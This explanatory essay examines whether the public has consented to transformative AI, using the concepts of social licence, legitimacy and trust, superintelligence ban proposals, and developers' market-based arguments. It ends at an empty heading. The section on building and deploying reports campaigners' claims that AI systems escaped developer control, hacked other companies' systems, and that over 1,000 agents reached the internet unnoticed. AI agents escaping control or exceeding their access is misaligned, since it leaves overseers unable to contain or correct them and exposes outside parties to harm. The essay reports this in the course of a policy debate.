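# Public consent to transformative AI: social licence, citizen trust and the public disagreements of AI developers

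## What social licence, legitimacy and trust mean

Transformative AI is AI capable of changing the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined the term roughly this way in 2016. This definition describes the technology's effects and leaves open what sort of machine would produce them. The developers of advanced AI are the companies that build it or its chips, along with the executives and researchers who speak from inside those companies or have recently left. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Nvidia is a developer because it makes chips, but it is hardly a frontier lab.

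A company's social licence to operate is the acceptance of its work by the people it affects. A company can hold every permit the law requires and still lack this acceptance. No authority issues it, and the people concerned can withdraw it at any time. Arguments over whether the public has consented to transformative AI rely on this idea and on two older ones, legitimacy and trust. Writers often treat the three as the same, which causes a good deal of confusion.

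### Where the phrase came from

Most histories of the term "social licence" begin with Jim Cooney, director of international and public affairs at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome. Thomson (2019), in *The social license to operate*, traces Cooney's use of the phrase to a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997. Cooney argued that a government permit was no longer enough, because local people could grant or withhold an unwritten licence of their own, and a mine without one risked conflict and delay. Two months later the phrase came up again at a World Bank meeting on mines and communities in Quito, Ecuador, where company staff, campaigners and residents all took to it.

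The date and setting are correct, and Cooney gives the same ones in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*. But Cooney did not invent the phrase. For *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, Vanclay (2026) searched newspaper and book databases and found several earlier uses, though not the inventor. The earliest is in Florence Hamrick's doctoral thesis on education, defended in November 1995, which describes colleges as having "something like a social license to operate". A Shell director used the words in a speech in June 1996, and the head of National Australia Bank used them that August. The shorter "licence to operate", with the same meaning, occurs 14 times in the 1995 report of a British inquiry into the future of companies. The inquiry's director, Mark Goyder, recalled hearing it in 1992 from a former managing director of BP,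 who said it was often used in the extractive industries. None of these early users presented the phrase as their own, and most wrote as if readers knew it, so it was probably already common in business circles.

The American paper industry was using the phrase "social licence" in 1996, so the usual account that it spread from mining to forestry cannot be quite right. Its meaning in forestry was certainly vague. When the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel tried to improve its social licence in the late 1990s, its managers looked for a definition, found none and made one up: "meeting social expectations beyond the law".

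Social licence entered medicine as an explanation for the failure of care.data, an English scheme to extract patients' records from family doctors' surgeries for health-service planning and research. The scheme was backed by statute and did not ask patients for consent. According to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*, leaflets sent to 26.5 million households did not directly mention care.data, and the scheme stopped in February 2014, within weeks of its launch, after patients and doctors objected loudly. In *The social licence for research*, Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) argued that the problem was not legal compliance. They argued that people cooperate with research when they think it is voluntary, reciprocal, free of exploitation and good for the public, and that a statute cannot make people believe this.

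Writers on AI then borrowed the idea from both fields. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a 'Social License'* told businesses that they would need more than the backing of shareholders and regulators to keep using AI at scale. Capasso and Umbrello (2023), in *Big Tech Corporations and AI*, recommended the mining concept to the largest technology companies, partly because those companies were moving into public services such as health care.

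### Four levels, and a mine in Bolivia

The consultants Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier set out the best-known model of social licence in a 2011 book chapter. It has four levels. At the lowest, people withhold or withdraw the licence, and the project meets blockades and lawsuits. The second level is acceptance, where people put up with the project, and the third is approval, where they are glad to have it. The highest is psychological identification, where residents see the project's future as their own and will defend it against outsiders.

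A project needs a different quality to reach each level, and it can also fall back to a lower one. It moves from rejection to acceptance by gaining legitimacy, which here means that the company follows local rules and norms. It moves from acceptance to approval by gaining credibility, which means that the company tells the truth and keeps its word, usually under a negotiated agreement on each side's obligations. The last step requires trust, which comes from shared experience and leaves each side willing to be vulnerable to the other.

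The model began with a study of how acceptance of San Cristobal, a zinc, lead and silver mine in south-western Bolivia, changed over 15 years. *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate*, by Boutilier and Thomson, describes that study and a later survey in which representatives of local groups rated about two dozen statements on a five-point scale.

To dig the pit, the company had to move a colonial-era village. This went fairly well at first, as committees worked out the relocation and the two sides agreed on 140 new houses, a hospital and schools. Residents expected mine construction and jobs as soon as they had moved, but the company was still trying to raise money in a poor market and waiting for government approvals. Men from the village marched in protest at how contractors treated local people, a regional peasants' federation campaigned against the mine, and the communities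 came to feel deceived by the managers. In the model's terms, the company had lost its legitimacy and so fell through the lowest boundary. Later the mine opened, the local economy improved, and the company and the villages settled into formal dealings with defined responsibilities. Boutilier and Thomson's *The Social License* describes the case as a licence earned, lost and regained.

In the opening chapter of *The Social License*, they say they developed their measure while working at the mine as community relations consultants, so they were not neutral observers. ENVJUSTICE (2015), a research project funded by the European Research Council, gave a harsher account. It said that the relocation and the company's use of water, in a region with 150 to 200 millimetres of rain a year, had set off constant local protests. Both accounts could be true of different years or neighbours. Still, companies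 judge their own standing with a model that rests on one case, as described by people who had worked on it.

### Legitimacy in two senses

"Legitimate" can mean that someone holds power rightly (the normative sense) or that people believe they do (the sociological sense). Power can easily be legitimate in only one of these senses, as when a population reveres an unjust king or despises an honest court.

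The sociological sense of legitimacy goes back to Max Weber's *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. Weber wanted to know why people obey. Fear and self-interest explain some obedience, but Weber thought that rulers who relied only on these would be insecure, and that rulers in every lasting system try to cultivate a belief that their rule is legitimate. The belief could rest on tradition, on a leader's charisma or on the legality of the rules. Weber described this belief without judging whether it was correct.

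The sociologist Mark Suchman adapted the idea to organisations in a 1995 article, "Managing Legitimacy". Suchman defined an organisation as legitimate when people generally perceive or assume that its actions are desirable or proper by their society's norms and beliefs. This legitimacy can be pragmatic (the organisation serves my interests), moral (it does what is right) or cognitive (it is so familiar that I no longer question it). For example, someone who uses a chatbot every day because it saves time has granted its maker some pragmatic legitimacy, but may never have considered whether the company ought to be building something more powerful.

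The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people believe an authority is legitimate. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts were legitimate were more likely to obey the law. People's views of their legitimacy depended mainly on whether the authorities had treated them fairly, and less on whether they had got the result they wanted. Political theorists draw a similar line between process legitimacy, which comes from how people reach a decision, and output legitimacy, which comes from its results. Tyler studied institutions that Chicagoans already knew, so his finding applies to a new technology only by analogy.

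Opinions about legitimacy also influence one another. In *Conceptualising social licence to operate*, Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 accounts of the concept and modelled how a person judges a project. That judgement depends partly on what the person thinks others believe, so a project can seem more acceptable to someone who thinks others accept it.

Most people use "social licence" to mean legitimacy in the sociological sense, or what a community in fact accepts. But both advocates and critics tend to shift to the normative sense and treat the licence as a reason why a project should or should not go ahead. *The Normativity of Social Licence* disputes that step, arguing that a community's approval is one consideration among others and does not settle whether a practice deserves approval. That seems right, since a town might welcome a factory that poisons the next town downstream.

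### Trust and whether anyone deserves it

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on someone. "An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust", a 1995 article by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, gives the standard account in management research. It defines trust as accepting vulnerability to another party's actions in the expectation that they will do something important to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. For example, a customer who watches the butcher's scales throughout has less need to trust the butcher.

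Three judgments about the other party affect that willingness. Ability is whether the party has the skill for the task at hand. It does not transfer between tasks, so a good tax lawyer may be a bad surgeon. Benevolence is whether the party wishes you well, apart from any profit it might make. Integrity is whether it holds to principles you find acceptable, including keeping its word. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman add that people also differ in how readily they trust others in general.

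The judgments can differ. A person might think that a frontier lab has the best engineers in the world, doubt that it cares what happens to her job, and expect it to drop its safety promises once a rival pulls ahead. Showing her a more capable model would not ease either concern and might well make both worse.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is whether the reliance is deserved. People can misjudge all three qualities, so they can trust a fraud or shun an honest firm. For this reason, the philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that more trust is a poor goal, and that people need ways to place their trust well. MIT Sloan Management Review warns companies that behaving responsibly does not guarantee that anyone will trust them. Companies naturally worry about that, but the public has at least as much reason to worry that good publicity will win a company trust that its conduct has not earned.

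### Objections to social licence

*Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2019) argues that the idea of a social licence threatens the rule of law, because no such document exists, yet opponents of a pipeline or a mine can cite its absence to declare the result of a proper legal process invalid. Cooney had been thinking of mines in developing countries when he used the phrase, and told The Canadian Press, in *How Social Licence Came To Dominate The Pipeline Debate In Canada* (2016), that he was "sometimes praised and sometimes blamed" for what followed. Vanclay answers that the licence is only a metaphor. The metaphor describes something companies should take seriously, since people can obstruct a project that a government has approved. But a protester who says that a lawful project must stop because it has no social licence needs a separate moral argument.

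The meaning of "the community" is another weak point. Stuart and colleagues found no agreement on who counts as a stakeholder, how to weigh groups that disagree, or how much consensus is enough. In response, some scholars speak of several licences, each from a different group, rather than one. This is surely more accurate, but it no longer settles whether a project has social licence when the town supports it and the farmers don't.

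The most damaging objection is that companies award the licence to themselves. Stuart and colleagues report that some companies keep the issues local, marginalise dissent and then announce that they have acceptance. People who are poor or divided may hate a mine but have no means of stopping it, so the project can go ahead despite their opposition. *In the shadows of social licence to operate*, a critique based on forestry in Latin America, lists co-optation and unequal power among the dangers, and adds that global certification schemes can silence grievances.

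Defenders have a few replies. Vanclay holds that only communities can grant the licence, that companies cannot declare that they have it, and that an absence of protest does not show that it exists. Others tie the concept to free, prior and informed consent, the right of Indigenous peoples and other affected groups to agree or refuse before work begins. In *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence*, Boutilier suggests that the two sides misunderstand each other because they have different balances of power in mind. The licence will seem like weak protection to a writer who imagines a village facing a multinational, but like a veto to one who imagines a national campaign against a lawful pipeline.

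Defenders of social licence also disagree about whether to measure it. Vanclay thinks nobody should try, while Boutilier and Thomson built a survey to do so. If silence proves nothing, an outsider has little means of telling acceptance from resignation without measurement. But if the company's consultants do the measuring, people will question the result.

### A concept made for one mine

At San Cristobal, one could map the people affected. The MIT Sloan article notes how quickly this group grows with AI. When the delivery company DHL wanted an AI system to sort pallets, it had to win over employees, unions and shareholders, whereas self-driving cars involve drivers, several layers of government and civil society. Transformative AI would affect everyone, including people who never use it and whose governments have no authority over the companies that make it.

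Some of those people are already involved without having agreed to it. Pierce, Gallifant and colleagues ask in *Defining the Social Licence of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2024) whether any social licence covers the mass collection of online text about individuals to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. In research ethics, the case for using people's data without consent depends on sufficient public benefit. Pierce and colleagues find that nobody has settled what counts as sufficient for these models, and that no authoritative body exists to decide.

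A worldwide public also has little leverage, whereas villagers can block a road. The nearest equivalent to those villagers in AI is people who live near data centres, some of whom have organised against the facilities. Most other people can vote for a politician, who may not take an interest, or decline to use a product.

It is also unclear what people would be consenting to. Villagers near a mine can see whether the jobs have come and whether the well is dry, but the largest benefits and harms predicted from transformative AI lie in the future, and specialists disagree about how likely they are. According to the Stuart review, people consider their own experience more reliable than hearsay and more readily believe information that fits their existing views. Almost nobody has experience that bears on the gravest questions about AI, and much of the information comes from the developers seeking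 the licence.

AI may be too broad a category for a single social licence. *Consumer Perspectives on Trust in and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 34 people's views on AI in health care, found that acceptance depended on the setting. Participants cared most about reliable performance in short-term care, and put more weight on relationships and support in long-term care. The study is small and covers only one field, but if acceptance varies that much between two kinds of care, a single verdict on AI as a whole may not mean much.

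Finally, the idea of a social licence assumes that people can withdraw it and that the activity can then stop, as when a mine closes. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, and if one frontier lab lost its licence and halted, its competitors could carry on. Goyder made a related point in 1993, writing that the conduct of business as a whole would affect each company's licence. AI companies' licences may depend even more on one another, because a person who objects to transformative AI has little to gain from stopping only one of the companies building it.

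## The view that the public must agree before transformative AI is built

Some critics of AI developers want the public to agree before a company builds the most powerful AI, since people may be unable to stop it once it exists. Most of these critics mean superintelligence, AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. That is a narrower category than transformative AI. A system that did half of the world's office work would transform the economy without being superintelligent, and it is unclear whether these critics would require consent for it too.

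Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," he is quoted as saying in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, takes the same view in his office's September 2026 press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*: "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future."

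### The argument from imposed risk

Campaigners seldom set the argument out step by step, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would expose everyone to a risk of grave harm, including people who never use it.
2. Some of that harm, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, would be irreversible.
3. The people who decide to build it stand to gain far more than most of the people they expose.
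4. It is wrong to impose a grave and irreversible risk on people, largely for one's own gain, unless they have agreed to it.
5. So nobody should build superintelligence until the people exposed to it have agreed.

Campaigners rely on expert opinion for the first two premises. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that many people put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Nobody can check such a figure against past cases. But the argument would still hold if the figure were much lower, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone amounts to about eight million expected deaths. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will reject the first premise.

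*The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by someone who signed a call for a ban, states the third premise, that without a global consensus "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't." Developers might rightly answer that they would die with everyone else, unlike a factory owner who lives upstream of the waste pipe. But accepting a deadly risk for themselves doesn't give them the right to impose it on others.

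The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because people impose risks on one another all the time. Every driver endangers pedestrians without asking them. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that banning every act that might harm someone would leave people unable to do much at all. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson later proposed a presumption that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, which gives way when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, put up with traffic because they also use ambulances and buses, and many of them drive.

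AI development does badly on Hansson's test at present. Most people cannot expose the developers to comparable risks, and they have no assurance of a share in the gains. But a government might meet the test's requirements of fairness and advantage without asking anyone's consent, perhaps by taxing AI profits and sharing them out. Sanders has proposed something similar, paying Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies, according to Gioino (2026) in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

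A defender of the fourth premise could reply that nobody can show that superintelligence would benefit everyone while specialists disagree about whether it would kill them. Doctors must ask before enrolling a patient in a trial, even one that will probably help. But a patient who refuses is protected without stopping the trial for others, whereas one person's refusal of superintelligence would have to stop it for everybody. A rule of individual consent would therefore give each of eight billion people a veto. Campaigners instead ask for the agreement of the public as a whole, which needs a separate defence.

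### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public agreement is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when there is also "strong public buy-in".

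The institute had organised an open letter in March 2023 asking AI labs to pause for at least six months. The prohibition in the new text would have no fixed length and would last until both conditions were met.

The Statement had more than 50,000 signatures by November 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and at least 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Hardin's list of signatories includes the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with five Nobel laureates. It also includes people who agree on little else, among them Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

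Not all signatories describe the Statement the same way. Russell called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which covers only the first of its two conditions, while Bengio wanted the public to have a much stronger say. The difference would matter if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public still said no. The prohibition would remain, but the argument from imposed risk could no longer justify it on the grounds of extinction. A defender would have to rely on other harms the preamble mentions, such as economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom or dignity. Many people would consider those grave enough, though letting a majority decide such matters is easier to defend than letting it decide whether everyone should face death.

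The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), published alongside the Statement, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proved safe, or should never be developed, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

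Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because a person who doesn't support the status quo may have no opinion.

The 64% figure also comes from a question about safety. It shows that most respondents wanted the Statement's first condition, but it is little evidence of whether they also wanted a public veto. Still, there is little sign in the poll that Americans have agreed to superintelligence.

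### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that would turn the demand for a ban into American law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence far more broadly than the Statement does. The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", any system that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

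The bill would also outlaw systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include helping to design weapons of mass destruction and deceiving humans. The Reason article objects that the bill would ban AI that frontier labs already have, because the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research and hack into computers. That objection looks sound given the bill's wording.

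The bill would pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. A few people inside the industry support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

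The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers, but it would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support that bill. A British bill also seeks a ban, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

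The Act gives the public a smaller role than the Statement does. Its ban on superintelligence is permanent, with no clause lifting it if the public comes to want the technology, and its pause on other systems ends when a department finishes its rules. Voters would be represented through Congress, which could repeal the ban. That may be enough for anyone who thinks the public gives or refuses consent through its elected representatives.

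### Building and deploying

Governments usually step in when a product is about to reach the public. A drug company can make a new compound without public consent, but it needs approval to sell it. The Statement and the Act both apply earlier, to development, and the Act also covers systems that a company uses only internally.

On this view, the public must agree before a system is built because a dangerous one might do its damage before anyone releases it. Sanders's office points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked other companies' systems. In one case, it says, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. None of these systems was superintelligent by the Statement's definition, and the account comes from people campaigning for a ban.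 But the incidents show that a model can escape its developer's control before release, which weakens the case for asking the public only at deployment.

If people were asked before a system was built, they would have to decide before anyone knew what it could do, so their consent is bound to be less informed than consent to deployment. One answer is to ask more than once. For advanced systems short of superintelligence, the Act would require companies to submit plans before development and to get final approval before public deployment, although the department would decide, rather than the public.

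### Nobody can speak for all humanity

After his remark about asking humanity, Aguirre said that the institute had asked, but it had asked 2,000 Americans. *Taking control* (2023) reports an older British poll in which 74% wanted the government to stop AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. Both countries are rich and English-speaking, and together they hold about 5% of the world's people. No institution can hold a vote of all humanity, many governments do not represent their own citizens, and children and people not yet born cannot answer a survey.

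Supporters of the view can reply that if nobody can speak for humanity, the head of a frontier lab cannot either, and that someone who lacks permission to impose a risk should refrain. This is a good reply to a developer who claims a mandate, but it makes the standard nearly impossible to meet, so a prohibition "until" the public agrees could become permanent. Some signatories would accept that. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

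Even within one country, it is unclear whether a majority can consent for a minority. Democracies let majorities build nuclear power stations and go to war, and those who are outvoted share the risk. They also protect some interests from majorities, and survival is surely among the strongest of those. A defender of the view can say that this is why the Statement calls for *strong* buy-in. But the Statement sets no threshold, and a high one would let a small group block a technology that a large majority wanted.

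Consent across borders is even harder to obtain, because Bolivians, unlike Americans, cannot vote on what a Californian company does. Supporters of this view propose an international agreement. The Act would direct the State Department to seek one, and the draft treaty describes what it might contain. Governments would then consent for their citizens, as they do in arms control. This arrangement is imperfect, but it would give the rest of the world more say than it has now.

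### What would count as agreement

The Statement does not say who would measure public buy-in, or how. Chatbot use is poor evidence of public buy-in. In 1748, David Hume mocked a similar argument, that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. People who use AI because their employer requires it, or because everyone else does, are in something like that position.

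Surveys can mislead as well. In the 2025 poll, most respondents expected superhuman AI to arrive, even though just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was shown to be safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). If a later poll found less opposition, some of the change might be due to resignation. Better evidence of consent would come from people who had heard the opposing arguments, had a real option to refuse and gave the same answer more than once. A referendum or an election fought on the question would meet part of that standard, but neither has happened. People who hold this view can fairly argue that not knowing how to recognise public agreement does not entitle anyone to assume it.

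### Whether waiting also does harm

In a Senate speech in early December 2026, Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). This assumes that waiting is safe. If superintelligence would cure diseases, people it would have saved will die during the delay, and they won't have been asked for their consent either.

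The usual reply is that medicine doesn't need superintelligence. Moore wants developers to move quickly on "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases" but not to build autonomous, smarter-than-human machines, and Casar says the Act would not pause all AI. The reply works if specialised tools can deliver most of the benefit. Nobody knows whether they can, and the Act's precursor traits might well cover the general-purpose models that scientists would want to use. The draft treaty openly lists forgone benefits among its disadvantages. Its supporters can still argue that delayed cures are better than extinction. How much delay this justifies depends on how likely extinction is, so the disagreement returns to the first premise.

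The other drawback is that a rival might build the technology first. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead of China. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objects to the Act on related grounds. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

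Supporters answer first that countries could stop together. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both said in early 2026 that they would favour slowing down if others did, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Their second answer is that no country would gain from building a machine nobody can control. This is a strong answer if control is close to impossible. But if a careful developer could probably control superintelligence and a careless one could not, it would matter a great deal which of them built it first. A country that waited for its citizens' agreement might then leave them exposed to a risk imposed by a foreign government they cannot vote out.

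## The view that acceptance is earned by useful results

Many people who build and sell AI expect public approval to come after people start using it. They think that people judge a technology by what it does for them, that fears fade with use, and that customers and courts punish companies whose products do harm. On this view, people consent to a technology gradually, by trying it and continuing to use it, and nobody needs to ask the public in advance.

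Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this view at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he warned that "we will quickly lose even the social permission to actually take something like energy" and turn it into tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce. He said this would happen if the tokens did not improve health, education, public services and the competitiveness of businesses large and small. His example was a farmer in rural India who used an early GPT model to find out about farm subsidies in a local language.

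Nadella's remark concedes that energy is scarce and that the public can stop letting AI companies use it. The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) reports that he also thought the benefits had to spread, and that he warned AI could become a speculative bubble if only technology companies and rich countries used it. But Nadella spoke of losing the public's permission, which implies that AI companies already have it, and he did not say when the public gave it.

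Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, puts more of the burden on the public. He argued in the Associated Press's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2026) that society needs new social norms for AI and that embracing it more fully would improve people's lives. A month later, he told Axios in *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) that overreacting to "science fiction" about AI could slow its adoption. If he is right, some people reject AI because they have heard misleading claims about it, and better products alone might not change their minds.

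### Output legitimacy

Nadella's argument resembles what political scientists call output legitimacy. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf set out the idea in *Governing in Europe* (1999), which contrasts government *by* the people, legitimate because its decisions reflect what citizens want, with government *for* the people, legitimate because its decisions solve problems citizens share. Scharpf was writing about the European Union, which had a weak claim to the first kind of legitimacy because few Europeans voted with European questions in mind. It could still claim the second kind wherever it did useful things its member states could not do alone. Central banks have a similar claim, since most people let unelected officials set interest rates as long as prices stay fairly stable.

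Scharpf thought that good results made power legitimate only if they served the common interest of a definite group of people, and if institutions such as elections, courts or independent expert bodies kept officials working towards that interest. A frontier lab has customers and investors, whose interests may differ from everyone else's. Satisfied customers show that the lab's product is good, but not that the lab should decide how fast the labour market changes.

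Legitimacy of this kind is also fragile. After the eurozone debt crisis, Scharpf argued in 2011 that monetary union had badly damaged the output legitimacy of governments that could no longer protect their citizens from economic collapse. AI companies that relied on results alone would have little other basis for public acceptance if AI caused widespread unemployment, even temporarily.

### The technology acceptance model

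Research on why people use computers seems to support the view more directly. Fred Davis developed the technology acceptance model in a 1986 doctoral thesis at MIT and tested its main measures in a 1989 article in *MIS Quarterly*. Companies were buying software that their staff avoided, and Davis wanted a way to predict which systems people would use. The model's two main predictors are perceived usefulness, which is how far a person believes a system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use, which is how far they believe using it would be free of effort.

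In the first of the article's two studies, 112 employees at an IBM laboratory in Toronto rated an email system and a text editor. In the second, 40 business students tried two graphics programs for an hour and predicted whether they would use them. Perceived usefulness correlated with reported use at 0.63 in the first study and with predicted use at 0.85 in the second, accounting for about 40% and 72% of the variation. Ease of use had weaker correlations, 0.45 and 0.59, and added little once Davis took usefulness into account, so people will apparently put up with an awkward program if it helps them enough.

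Later researchers have applied the model to technologies from online banking to chatbots, and its main finding has held up well. But "acceptance" in the model's name means that a person uses the system, while in a social licence it means that the people an activity affects are willing to let it continue. An office worker might find an AI assistant extremely useful and still vote for a candidate who promises to restrict the company that made it. The model could predict that the worker would use the assistant, but it was not designed to predict the vote.

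The model also leaves out people who never use the system. Davis had no reason to ask them, because an email program at IBM had little effect on anyone outside the building.

### Whether fears fade with use

Some evidence suggests that familiarity makes people more accepting of AI. In "Adopting AI" (2023), Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and colleagues used surveys of American adults to study support for autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People who knew more about AI and similar technologies were more supportive of all of these except weapons. People who had used ride-hailing apps, and so were used to letting a stranger drive, were more positive about self-driving cars. But respondents were less supportive of AI that would affect their own lives directly, especially if it automated something they already knew how to do.

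These surveys can't show that experience caused the support, because people who like technology are also more likely to learn about it. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found nearly the opposite in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Marketing*. People who understood AI less were more open to using it, partly because it seemed magical to them. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the surveys measured support for particular applications and the article measured willingness to use AI. Still, a company would be unwise to assume that everyone who learns about its technology will come to like it.

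Using an AI product probably dispels fears that it is difficult or useless. It is less likely to dispel the fear that AI will take someone's job, because an impressive product makes that fear more reasonable.

### Markets and courts

People who hold this view have to explain what happens when a product is harmful. Huang did so in September 2026 at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce. "The market forces are already there," he said, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026). In his view, companies should decide for themselves not to release dangerous products, and should pause if they feel that something is out of control.

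Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a fuller case the same day, during a dispute among developers over pacing. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) quotes him as writing that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". An agent is an AI system that acts for its user, for example by answering email or making purchases, and it is misaligned if it pursues something other than what it should. Zuckerberg expected labs that neglected alignment to fall behind, and said they also faced "significant liability" for harm. As evidence, he said Meta had held back its own agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same.

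This argument is persuasive when the customer is the person at risk. Someone who gives an agent access to her bank account has a strong reason to avoid one that loses her money, and she will tell her friends if it does. The Muse delay is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, though one example from the company's own chief executive doesn't show how often.

The important words in Zuckerberg's sentence are "with them". An agent that helps a fraudster write letters to pensioners is aligned with its user. The pensioners aren't customers, so they can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on someone outside it and that the price leaves out.

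Even well-meaning companies with strong incentives to avoid mistakes make expensive ones. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company whose customers pay for reliability, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. Most of the stranded passengers had probably never heard of CrowdStrike. The company still kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the months that followed.

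Defenders of the view can answer that liability addresses this problem, because courts can make a company pay people who never bought anything from it, which markets can't do. Roach (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* that Huang said labs running unsafe experiments should be shut down, and pointed to civil and criminal liability for rogue agents. Herrera (2026) reports in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* that Benioff, who runs Salesforce, told AI companies to regulate themselves or get sued.

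But the law that courts would apply to AI is still unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The parties settled in early 2026, before a verdict. The European Union has revised its product liability rules to cover software, including AI, but the new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

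Liability also works badly for very large harms. The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that a party has too little reason to be careful if it couldn't pay for all the damage it might do. If a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $1 billion, which is 1% of its value. If the harm were human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed narrowing this gap by requiring companies to carry insurance and to pay punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. That might well help, but it would require changes to the law, and Huang told the Dreamforce audience that none were necessary.

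### Offers to towns near data centres

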